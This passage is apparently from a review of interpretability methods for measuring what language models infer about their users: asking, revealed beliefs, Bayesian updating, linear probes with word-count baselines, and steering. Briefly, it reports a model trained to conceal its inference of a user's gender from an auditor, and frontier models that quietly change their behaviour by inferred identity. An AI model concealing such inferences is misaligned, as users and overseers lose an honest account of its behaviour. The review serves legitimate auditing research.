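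Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models about their users in two ways. In the free-form version, they ended a conversation with a question such as "What gender do you think I am?" and had a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, classify the answer. In the multiple-choice version, they listed the possible answers and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter. Holmov and colleagues used only multiple choice, because a model may refuse an open question, hedge or give an answer that fits none of the categories. The order of the options can also affect the model's answer, so they rotated the options, varied the wording and averaged the results.

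Without such precautions, the answers can be almost useless. One experiment in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* gave the small model Llama-3.2 3B 600 conversations and asked whether each user was a child, an adolescent, an adult or an older adult. The model answered "child" for most users of every age, although some probes could predict the age group from its activations with 95% accuracy. "Child" was the first option in the question. The scoring may have made the results worse, because it counted only the first age group an answer named, so a model that repeated the list before choosing would have scored as answering "child".

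A well-designed question can still get a misleading answer. Developers often train models not to guess at sensitive traits, and Choi and colleagues found that asking worked less well for gender than for other attributes, perhaps because gender is more controversial to talk about. A model trained to be kind may reassure a programmer who asks "Do I sound like a beginner?" even if it has inferred that they are one. A question can also suggest its own answer, as when a user asks "Do you think I'm a nurse?" in a conversation that hasn't mentioned nursing.

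*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to answer as though it knew the user's gender and instructed never to reveal this, so that asking it directly would fail. An auditor, also a language model, had to infer the gender from clues such as gendered words in the replies. Ordinary models can behave similarly. Holmov and colleagues cite a finding by Zhong and colleagues that frontier models change their behaviour based on who they infer the user is, but rarely mention it.

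Asking a model why it gave a reply is no more reliable. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* rejects this approach because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own output.

### Revealed beliefs, step by step

Choi and colleagues' alternative is to infer the belief from replies to ordinary requests. They begin by writing follow-up requests whose answers depend on the attribute. Where to renew a driving licence depends on the user's country, how many calories to eat depends on how much they exercise, and what to wear to a friend's wedding often depends on gender. They add a request to the conversation and sample several replies. For each reply, a judge model chooses which value of the attribute the assistant was assuming, with "none of the above" as an option. The judge sees the options in several random orders, and the researchers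 average its probabilities over orders and replies:

p(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ J(a | yᵢ, oⱼ)

p(a) is the revealed belief that the attribute has the value a, N is the number of replies, and m is the number of orders of the options. J(a | yᵢ, oⱼ) is the judge's probability that reply yᵢ assumes a when the options appear in order oⱼ.

A model might recommend a dress to anyone, so the researchers repeat the procedure with the request alone, leaving out the information about the user. This gives a baseline, p₀(a). The effect of the information is the difference:

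Δ(a) = p(a) − p₀(a)

Choi and colleagues use the baseline to filter their synthetic training data. They keep an example only if the intended value is the most probable one and Δ is greater than 0.01.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user mentions her netball team and then asks what to wear to a wedding. The first reply recommends a dress, and the judge's average probabilities are 0.94 for a woman, 0.01 for a man and 0.05 for none of the above. The second reply recommends "a suit or a dress", and the probabilities are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60. Averaging the two replies gives a revealed belief of 0.595 for a woman, 0.08 for a man and 0.325 for none of the above. If the baseline for a woman is 0.42, then Δ is 0.175, and mentioning netball seems to have made a difference. If the baseline is 0.60, then Δ is −0.005, and the replies give no evidence that the model inferred anything from the netball,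 even though "woman" is still the most probable value.

Two replies are too few to support a claim about one user. If half of a model's replies clearly assume the user is a woman and half clearly don't, the average of two replies has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.25/2), or about 0.35. With 100 replies, it falls to 0.05. Choi and colleagues used only two replies per example for their largest dataset, which is reasonable for filtering about 400,000 examples. But with two replies, a threshold of 0.01 removes little noise, and the filter depends mainly on requiring the most probable value to be the intended one.

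The judge can also make mistakes. If it sees the message about netball, it may infer that the user is a woman and attribute its own inference to the assistant. Choi and colleagues avoided this in their largest dataset by putting the information about the user in a system prompt that the judge did not see. Two stronger models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, also rechecked examples and sometimes caught the first judge's errors.

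Subtracting a baseline doesn't help when a request gets the same answer for nearly everyone. For example, when the model wrote third-person stories about the user, the main character was almost always female. A story usually needs a main character of some gender, so the model uses a default when the conversation contains few clues. The only explanation Choi and colleagues give is that the question itself can bias how the model represents the user. The default may instead concern characters in stories, not the user. In both cases, a female character is about as likely when the model takes the user to be a man as when it takes the user to be a woman, so the character's gender is almost no evidence of what the model believes about the user's gender. The bias did not cause this problem in their synthetic data, where the clues about the user were much clearer.

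### Results on synthetic and real users

The largest dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often someone exercises. Each example pairs a system prompt that reveals an attribute, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", with a request that depends on it. Only 78,964 of 399,232 pairs (about 20%) passed the filter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 109,514 of 421,632 (about 26%) passed for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the rest were poor examples. But many system prompts stated the attribute outright, so in other cases the model probably had the information but gave a reply that didn't show it. A reply that reveals no belief is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

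In a second dataset, SelfDescribe, invented users describe themselves in ways that hint at their gender, country, occupation or religion. One user says they can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. The user then asks for a Wikipedia-style biography box, and the researchers write the start of the model's reply, up to "country =". This leaves the model little room to avoid answering, but it comes close to asking outright.

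The third, PRISM, contains real conversations between people and chatbots, and the users' answers to a demographic survey. The clues are much subtler, as when a man asks how to earn extra money to pay off his credit cards. In this dataset, Choi and colleagues studied revealed beliefs only for gender and only in the 8B model. They kept conversations in which a biography box and an obituary implied the same gender, whether or not that gender was correct, instead of using a baseline.

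They compared direct asking with a decoder, a copy of the language model that they trained to answer questions about the original's activations. On PRISM, the decoder for the 8B model matched users' true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for direct asking. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true gender did. If the 61% and 73% come from the same conversations, the revealed belief must have been wrong for at least 12% of users, because an answer can match the belief but not the truth only when the belief is wrong. This is good evidence that a method's accuracy about users can differ from its accuracy about the model's beliefs, at least for gender in a small model.

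For the 70B model, the decoder matched users' true gender 47% of the time, compared with 26% for free-form questions and 6% for multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would do much better than 6%, so the model was probably avoiding the question, perhaps by choosing an option other than male or female. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. That is plausible, but two models from the same family are weak evidence of a trend. Choi and colleagues also had no unbiased follow-up requests for this model, so they could not tell whether the decoder's errors came from misreading the model or from the model being wrong about its users.

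Asking the 8B model directly worked well for many of the other attributes, especially with multiple choice. It may be good enough for an uncontroversial attribute such as employment status. Choi and colleagues also require that editing the activations change the revealed belief, since a readout could match the model's behaviour without capturing what causes that behaviour.

### Consistency across requests and turns

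If a model believes that a user is a woman, the belief should affect more than its advice about weddings. To test this, each follow-up request should go to a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise, once the model has recommended a dress, its later replies may treat the user as a woman only to stay consistent with the word "dress" earlier in the conversation.

A belief about the user should also last when the subject changes, until there is a reason to change it. A response to nearby words might fade as the user's introduction recedes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) measured the model's view of its user when the user introduced themselves and again after one, three and six more rounds of conversation, using both the model's internals and its answers to the user's questions.

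A model's answers can be consistent even when the belief behind them is unstable. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. The model secretly picked one of ten numbers, or one of ten named things, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy which item it had picked. In the number game, GPT-4o's pick changed on 43% of turns and at least once in every game, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed on every turn. Yet a judge model found no contradictions in either model's answers.

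These models may never have picked anything. The choice was not written down, so each time someone asked, the model may have produced an item that fitted its answers so far. Luo and colleagues' title refers to internal beliefs, but they measured them by asking the models. The picks stopped drifting when the text included the chosen item. Beliefs about users should therefore be more stable, because the user's own words stay in the conversation. Instability is a greater concern when those words contain little evidence, since a model might make up a gender each time a request needs one, just as it may have made up a number.

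Stability and consistency have to be measured separately, because training can improve one with little or no effect on the other. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its pick stable, the share of turns on which the pick changed fell from 37% to 14%, but every game still contained a contradiction. A different training objective cut contradictions to 14% of games, but the pick still changed on 32% of turns.

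### Whether the guess follows the evidence

A model's belief about its user should change with the evidence, and Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a flight-booking task in which they could calculate by how much. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each of these features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are 5⁴ = 625 combinations of weights, or 624 possible users after excluding the one who gives every feature a weight of 0.

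Qiu and colleagues compared the models with a program they call the Bayesian Assistant. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely, and after each choice it rules out those who would have chosen differently:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) × P(θ)

θ is a set of four weights, and P(choice | θ) is 1 if a user with those weights would have made that choice and 0 if not. The program then recommends a flight using the average weights of the users who remain. By the last round it was right 81% of the time, according to van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*.

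The language models, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, did much worse, and most barely improved after the first round. An earlier paper on the task, *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference Over User Preference States?*, reports the same plateau for Gemma 2. Qiu and colleagues found that extending the game to 30 rounds did not help Gemma either. People who took the assistant's role did improve, though they also fell short of the Bayesian Assistant. All of these models are now old, so current ones may do better.

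Van Steenkiste and Linzen write that models often fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the simulated users with 500 people, the original models did well after one round but still didn't improve in later rounds. Many people want cheap flights, so the default guess suited them. Early accuracy may therefore reflect only the default, and improvement across rounds is better evidence that a model is learning about a particular user.

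But poor recommendations do not prove that a model has failed to learn the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues also had the user ask, in a separate copy of the conversation, "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?", and ask the same about the other features. They then calculated which flight best fitted the answers. These calculated recommendations were generally more accurate than those the original models made directly, and the two agreed less than half the time. (Two random picks from three flights would agree a third of the time.) Gemma 2's recommendations hardly improved even when the researchers told it what the Bayesian Assistant had inferred about the user, so it apparently had trouble using preferences to choose a flight.

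For flights, then, the model's answers when asked were better evidence of what it had inferred than its recommendations were. Telling a user that she likes cheap flights is not sensitive, but weighing four features at once to recommend a flight is hard. The reverse may hold for gender, since stating a user's gender is sensitive but recommending a dress is easy. The choice between the two kinds of evidence therefore depends partly on whether the model is more likely to conceal the belief or to use it badly.

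Training improved the models' updating. Qiu and colleagues found that training models on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, worked better than training them on the users' actual choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested the resulting versions of Gemma 2 more closely. The version trained on the Bayesian Assistant matched its recommendations 84% of the time, the version trained on users' choices matched them 69% of the time, and the original was near chance. Neither shuffling the first four rounds nor replacing one of the user's choices with a random one significantly changed either trained version's score, but replacing three choices lowered both. When the version trained on the Assistant was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's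 second choice and 17% to its last. A simple association between words would be unlikely to produce this pattern of errors.

The review *Everything Is Prediction* describes two general tests of this kind. *Everything Is Prediction* reports that language models only partly pass them. One is exchangeability, which means that the order of the evidence should not matter when the order carries no information. The other is the martingale property, under which a belief should equal the average of what it is expected to become after the next piece of evidence:

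P₁(a) = E[P₂(a)]

Suppose a model is 60% confident that a user is a novice, and her next message is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%. The average is 60%, which matches its current confidence, so the model passes. If every message she might plausibly send would raise its confidence, its confidence should have been higher already. The order test needs more care with real users, because someone who asks basic questions in March and advanced ones in June has probably learned something, and the reverse order would suggest a different explanation.

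The user can also change abruptly, as when a parent takes over a child's chat. The experiments on Llama-3.2 3B used 96 invented conversations with such a change, announced in half of them. Each had two messages from a user in one age group, then three from a user in another. The age readings switched quickly, but they came from a probe rather than from the model's behaviour. Speed was measured as the number of turns until the first reading of the new age group, whether or not later readings stayed there. To test this through behaviour, researchers could ask the model for a film recommendation after each message and see when the suggestions changed.

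### What consistent behaviour leaves open

A model's replies may stay consistent across many requests and changes of subject, and shift sensibly with new evidence, even if the model keeps no lasting record of what the user is like. The whole conversation is available each time it writes a word, so it can work out the user's country again from "I can see the Eiffel Tower from my kitchen" whenever a request depends on it. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) cites evidence that looking back at earlier text plays a key role in how models track beliefs. A model that works out the country each time can give the same answers as one that works it out once and stores the result. On Schwitzgebel's account, which counts only dispositions, both could believe that the user lives in France. For someone who thinks a belief must be a stored inner state, it matters which kind of model gave the answers.

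Different beliefs can also lead to the same reply. A model that thinks a user cares about price and one that thinks she cares about speed will both recommend a flight that is cheap and fast. Tsvilodub and colleagues stress that even if a model's choices are perfectly Bayesian, they do not identify the beliefs behind them. Offering a cheap, slow flight alongside an expensive, fast one would distinguish these two beliefs, but a researcher would have to think of both beliefs to design that test.

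Writing the rival explanations as rules lets researchers compare how well each predicts a model's choices. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* describes an experiment that does this. A model sees the route a learner took through a network of paths with rewards, and reveals one connection to help the learner find a better route. The researchers fit several rules to the model's choices. One depends on inferring which connections the learner doesn't know about, while others, such as pointing out the most rewarding connection, ignore the learner's knowledge. To test a claim about a user's expertise in the same way, researchers could compare a rule based on estimated expertise with one that counts technical words, using new conversations in which experts write plainly and novices paste in jargon.

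A model can also hold more information about its user than its behaviour shows. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the activations of the Gemma version trained on correct answers and found more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

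## Reading user attributes from activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for information about the user that doesn't appear in its replies. They usually use a linear probe. A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret because a high score can reflect how the test conversations were written more than what the model has inferred about the user.

### How a linear probe works

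A probe takes the activations at one layer for one token. In Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, that is a list of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x · θ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and x · θ is the sum of their products. With invented numbers and only two activations, x = (2, −1) and θ = (1.5, 0.5) give a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. Training adjusts the weights so that the probability is high for, say, conversations with women and low for the rest. Geometrically, the weights pick out a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it. Since a linear probe can only weigh and add, its success suggests that the information was already in an accessible form.

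The best-known probes for user attributes come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Yida Chen and colleagues needed conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They found no suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write them. A typical prompt said the user was male and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The models wrote 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns. When GPT-4 guessed the attributes from the text, it agreed with the assigned label for 88% of conversations on age, 93% on gender and 95% on socioeconomic status. It could rarely judge education unless the user mentioned it.

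After the user's last message, the researchers added the start of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its final word. They trained a separate probe to distinguish each group from all the others, using 80% of the conversations, and tested the probes on the remaining 20%. At the best layers, these "reading probes" identified the right group 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

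The added sentence prompts the model to work out the attribute, so the reading probes' scores show what the model can infer when prompted. The researchers also trained probes at the end of the user's own message, where nothing had raised the subject. They called these "control probes" because they used them to control the model's replies. The control probes scored between 91% and 96%, and they are better evidence of what the model has inferred when it starts to answer an ordinary question.

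Both kinds of probe were far more accurate than asking the model. When the user asked Llama-2-Chat to name their gender, it was right in only 10% of conversations, mostly because it refused to guess. In one example, the model's middle layers favoured the correct gender as the next word, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

### Accuracy that rises with depth

Yida Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate from the early layers to the later ones. They took this to suggest that the probes were not just picking up information from the raw text. The words of the conversation are available from the start, so a probe that only detected words should already do well in the early layers. If a probe does better in later layers, the model must have computed something in between.

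The rise in accuracy across layers is weaker evidence of a belief about the user than it looks, because the probe reads the last word of the added sentence, and that sentence ends in "is" in every conversation. Before the first layer, the numbers for that word are the same whoever the user is, so no probe could do better than chance. Accuracy has to rise as the layers bring in information from earlier in the conversation. The rise does show that the model gathers relevant information at that word, but that information could be a conclusion about the user or, as the text-cue explanation holds, a rough tally of words like "husband" and "homework".

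### What the words alone can predict

Garg's word-count classifier tests the text-cue explanation more directly. It was trained on the same collection of conversations as the probes, and Garg calls its accuracy the floor. The table compares this floor with the accuracy of the published reading probes.

| Attribute | Chance | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% (97–99%) | 98% | 0.11 |
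| Gender | 50% | 92% (89–94%) | 94% | 0.27 |
| Education | 33% | 97% (96–98%) | 96% | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% (95–98%) | 97% | 0.14 |

Every reading probe scored within the floor's interval, and every control probe scored below the floor. Counting only the user's words gave almost the same floor, so the cues are in the invented users' messages and not just in the chatbot's replies.

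The last column measures how much a probe adds to the floor:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the gap between the ceiling and the floor is the headroom. Garg could not estimate the ceiling for these conversations and set it to 1, the highest possible value. For gender, the rounded figures give

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

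Garg calculated the published value, 0.27, from unrounded figures. At face value, it means the probe recovered about a quarter of what the wording did not explain.

That would be a modest success for the probe, but the estimate is very unstable. U would be 0.45 if the true floor were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, and zero if the floor were 0.94. The two-point gap between probe and floor is about ten of the 480 conversations in the gender test set. The floor is so close to a perfect score that a few conversations can turn a failure into a success, so Garg relies on the raw scores. The negative value for education is no more informative. The probe did slightly worse than the word counts, but the activations might still contain something that the counts lack. To check, a researcher could test whether a classifier given both the counts and the activations beats one given only the counts.

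The ceiling and the floor are also uncertain. If some conversations don't reveal the user's gender, the true ceiling is below 1 and U should be higher. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower U.

The word-count classifier even did better than GPT-4 on age, matching the assigned label for 98% of conversations compared with 88%. Unlike GPT-4, it was trained on the labels, so it could learn how the conversations GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote for children differed from those for adolescents. It may also have learned quirks of how those two models write. To test this, Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy was 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversation. That is plausible for age and status, where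 a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 93% and 97%. For gender it scored only 77%, so Llama-2-Chat's invented men and women seem to be harder to tell apart whichever model's conversations the classifier is trained on.

The result doesn't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model, because the prompts told the writers to make the user's attribute evident. Both a model that represents its user in detail and one that only counts words should score very highly on such conversations.

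Probes for sycophantic replies have the same problem. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares them with a word-count classifier and reports a gap of only 0.01 to 0.03 for a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

But a probe can also score far above the floor. Garg applied the method to published probes for whether a statement is true. A word-count classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored 49% on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing. The published probes, also trained on number comparisons, scored 97% on the translations, so U was 0.94. Wording that reveals the answer for number comparisons doesn't help with translations, so the probes must have picked up something that the two kinds of statement share inside the model.

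### Random labels and untrained networks

A floor measures how much the text reveals. An older concern is that the probe itself learns the task, using the activations only to recognise its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with probes that labelled words by part of speech. For comparison, they assigned each distinct word a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. No language model could have learned these labels, so they reasoned that a probe could predict them only by memorising them. They subtracted accuracy on the random labels from accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity.

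A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the flexible probe could also memorise most of the random ones. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers, which is another reason for caution about arguments from accuracy at different depths. In the language model ELMo, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

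A user's age doesn't belong to any one word, so a control task for user attributes needs a different design. One that could be adapted comes from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which trains probes to predict whether activations from a given point in a model's reasoning will work when patched into another run. Earlier points work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the position. The control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same random label. A control for user attributes could use the topic of conversation instead of position. A researcher could randomly assign a gender to each topic, such as "female" for all conversations about travel and "male" for all those about cooking, and see how well the probe learns these labels. If it learns them about as well as the users' real genders, its success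 on the real genders may come from recognising topics.

A probe can pass a random-label test without beating a baseline that uses only the text. *From Encoding to Generation*, a 2026 paper on emotion, reports both comparisons for a probe that distinguishes ten emotions. The probe was right 63.6% of the time. When it was trained on shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 10.6%, about chance, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the probe's accuracy. But word counts alone reached 54.6%. The text could therefore account for 44 of the 53 points that a reader would credit to the model from the shuffled-label result alone.

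*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success in predicting random labels must come from the probe. Activations may carry enough information about which word they belong to to make the random labels easy to learn.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing and several other methods can produce plausible findings even in neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. An untrained network still mixes information from earlier words into later ones, so a probe may be able to recover some of it. Training the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of Llama-2-Chat would show how much of its 94% accuracy on gender depends on what the model learned.

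### Testing on other people and other topics

A probe that relies on the habits of two chatbots playing human users should do badly on real people. Yida Chen and colleagues tested their gender probes on 3,044 Reddit users, giving the model five comments from each. Without further training, the reading probe scored 85%, averaging its accuracy for men and for women, and the control probe scored 70%. This is the best evidence in their study that the reading probe had learned more than the quirks of the synthetic data. But Reddit users also give clues to their gender, such as mentioning a wife or boyfriend, so the result needs a baseline, such as the score of a word-count classifier trained on the synthetic conversations and tested on the same comments.

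They also tested a dashboard based on the probes with 19 people. After six turns, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Guessing "adult", "female" and "college" for everybody would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" age group, and 11 were women.

Larger collections of real conversations give much lower scores. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 34,500 conversations from people who had reported their own demographics. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B and scored them with macro F1, which weights all groups equally and has a maximum of 100. With one exception, the probes beat random guessing and always choosing the largest group in some later layers. But the best scores were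 about 40 when the probes had to distinguish all the groups, and about 70 for two groups of equal size.

Even these scores may partly reflect topic. Younger people talked more about looking for jobs, and people in Europe and the Americas talked more about pets, so a probe could beat guessing by recognising the topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not compare the probes with a classifier that knew only the topic or the words, but they found that topic predicted the models' advice much better than demographics did. When two users discussed different topics, Gemma's salary recommendations to them differed by $1,677 on average if they belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,681 if they did not.

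Role-played and real conversations are both hard to learn from. In role-play, the words give away so much that a word counter can infer the attribute nearly as well as a careful reader. A single real conversation may reveal so little about its author that even a careful reader would do little better than a word counter. A good test needs conversations from which a careful reader could work out the attribute but a word counter could not. For example, one user might mention being born the year the Berlin Wall came down, while another says her mother was born that year. The probe would have to be tested on events that never appeared in its training data.

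*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows that such a design can work, although its probes predict which abilities a request calls for, not who is asking. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes were right about 79% of the time, while three text-based classifiers scored about 62%. A similar test for age would include requests such as a retired teacher asking about the video game her grandson plays.

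### When a stereotype contradicts the user

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández object more specifically that the chatbots writing the role-played data conveyed users' attributes mostly through stereotypes. A probe trained on such data can't separate what a model infers about a person from its associations with stereotyped topics such as beer or makeup. They therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates, controlling both what users said about themselves and which foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits they mentioned.

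They trained their probes only on introductions. Some stated an attribute, as in "Hello I am a 16-year-old", and others stated none, so the probes could also classify a user as "no information". The probes reached 100% accuracy on these introductions in all three models, but a search for the stated words would do nearly as well. The results were more informative when users stated no attribute but mentioned stereotyped interests. In Gemma 2 9B, the probes classed users with stereotypically Asian interests as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the interests were neutral. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When asked directly, the models almost never named the stereotyped group.

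This result is better evidence than a high score on role-played conversations, because a word counter trained only on the introductions would have no data on miso soup. Something inside the model connects the soup with the statement "I am Asian". But the model might connect the soup only with the word "Asian", and not with the user. The models' defaults are another reason for caution, because the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child" as the conversation went on, even with neutral interests.

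The researchers then made the two kinds of cue conflict by having a user state one identity and spend six rounds discussing interests associated with another. In Gemma, the probes often followed the stereotype. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, they chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated one 24% to 39% of the time. Stereotypes affected Llama less, but its probes still gave some users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

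If a user says he is white, his liking miso soup is not a good reason to conclude that he is Asian. If the probes read Gemma's beliefs about its users correctly, Gemma gives far too little weight to what users say about themselves. The probes may instead detect which group the recent conversation is associated with. A running tally of associations would produce the same result, because six stereotypes would outweigh one explicit statement.

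Gemma's replies help decide between these readings for gender. When users' interests clashed with their stated gender, its answers to requests for advice or creative writing mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those interests 8 to 26 percentage points more often, so the shift was not confined to the probe. A useful next step would be to compare "I am really into clothing design" with "my wife is really into clothing design", varying whose interest it is as Viégas and Wattenberg did with cars.

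Stereotypes, names and outright statements are also different kinds of evidence, and a probe trained on one may not work on another. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) argues that researchers cannot treat such cues as interchangeable. The cues differ in how strongly they suggest a group, and each brings other features of language with it. For example, the probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on planted cues did badly on natural conversations.

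### Labels from the model's belief

All these probes were trained on labels for who the user is, or who a chatbot was pretending to be, rather than who the model takes the user to be. One man in the dashboard study noticed that the probe classified him as female and that the chatbot was recommending dresses. The probe would be marked wrong against his real gender, but it seems to have correctly detected that the model took him to be a woman. Yida Chen and colleagues report several such cases.

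Holmov and colleagues trained probes to predict each model's own most probable answer to multiple-choice questions about 13 user attributes. The probes scored about 0.7 out of 1 on new conversations. If a model has learned to avoid guessing someone's income, a probe trained this way learns to predict that evasion. Such probes also still need to be compared with a baseline that only counts words, because the words that lead a model to answer "female" can also let a word counter predict that answer. Holmov and colleagues compared their probes with probes on random vectors, which are much easier to beat.

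Labels can also come from behaviour, as in the revealed beliefs that Choi and colleagues used to judge their decoder. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, avoided labelling the user's identity by pairing conversations that contained a demographic cue with neutral ones. In five models, the size of the cue's effect on an internal signal correlated with the size of its effect on the recommendations, with a correlation as high as 0.87. A signal that predicts how much the model's recommendations will change is closer to a belief than one that only matches a survey answer. However, the cue might affect the signal and the recommendations separately, which a correlation can't rule out.

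### A checklist for probe scores

1. Find out whether the labels record who the users are or who the model takes them to be.
2. Check where the probe reads. If the researchers added a sentence about the attribute, the score shows what the model can infer when prompted.
3. Work out what a constant guess would score on the same people. In a small or uniform sample, it may beat the probe.
4. Look for a text-only floor on the same training and test data. If the study doesn't report one, anyone with the conversations and labels can compute it without running the model.
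5. Compare the probe's score with the floor's interval before looking at U. With less than about ten points of headroom, U is mostly noise.
6. Look for results with random labels and with an untrained network. They test whether the probe or the bare architecture could produce the score.
7. Give more weight to tests on new writers, topics and kinds of cue, provided that the floor faced the same change.
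8. Look for cases where the words and the user come apart, such as denials, descriptions of relatives and interests that clash with a stated identity.
9. See whether the reading still predicts the model's replies when it is wrong about the user, as it did for the man in the dashboard study.

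## Changing the internal state and watching the answer

Even a probe that predicts a model's replies may detect information the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while keeping the text the same, then check whether the reply changes.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it writes a reply:

h′ = h + Nv

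h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, v is a direction and N is the strength of the push. To find a direction for expertise, a researcher can average the activations from conversations with experts, do the same for novices, and subtract one average from the other. She then asks the model the same question with and without the added vector. If the steered reply is more technical, moving the activations in that direction is enough to make replies more technical. But the model may not rely on that direction when nobody is pushing it.

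Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. To study beliefs about users, she could patch between two conversations that differ only in whether the user says she is 16 or 71.

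Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave everything else as it was:

h_B′ = h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

Here v has length 1, and p_A and p_B are the components along v of the activations from runs A and B. The result has A's component along v and B's components in every direction perpendicular to v.

Ablation removes a signal, for example by setting p_A to zero in the same formula, which leaves nothing along v. If a cue then stops affecting the answer, the model was relying on the signal. If the cue still has its effect, the result is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes take over when one stops working.

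Yan and colleagues removed the internal signal they had found for demographic cues to test whether the cues affect recommendations through it. Removing the signal for one cue could suppress that cue's influence, often more effectively than a prompt telling the model to ignore demographics, and largely preserved the model's scores on general benchmarks. Removal is better evidence than steering that the model ordinarily uses the signal, because it takes away something the model computed itself. But whether researchers could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

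### Setting the user's age, gender and status

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* describes a direct test of whether changing a model's view of its user changes its replies. Yida Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of four attributes, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" for gender. They had Llama-2-Chat-13B answer each question twice. For the gender questions, they steered it towards "female" for one reply and "male" for the other. For the other attributes, they contrasted older adults with adolescents, college graduates with people who had only some schooling, and high with low socioeconomic status. They steered ten layers at once until each reply was complete. They then asked GPT-4 to match each reply to the kind of user.

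The researchers tried both their control probes, trained at the end of the user's message, and their reading probes, trained after a sentence that mentioned the attribute.

| Attribute | Steering success, control probe | Steering success, reading probe | Reading accuracy, control probe | Reading accuracy, reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
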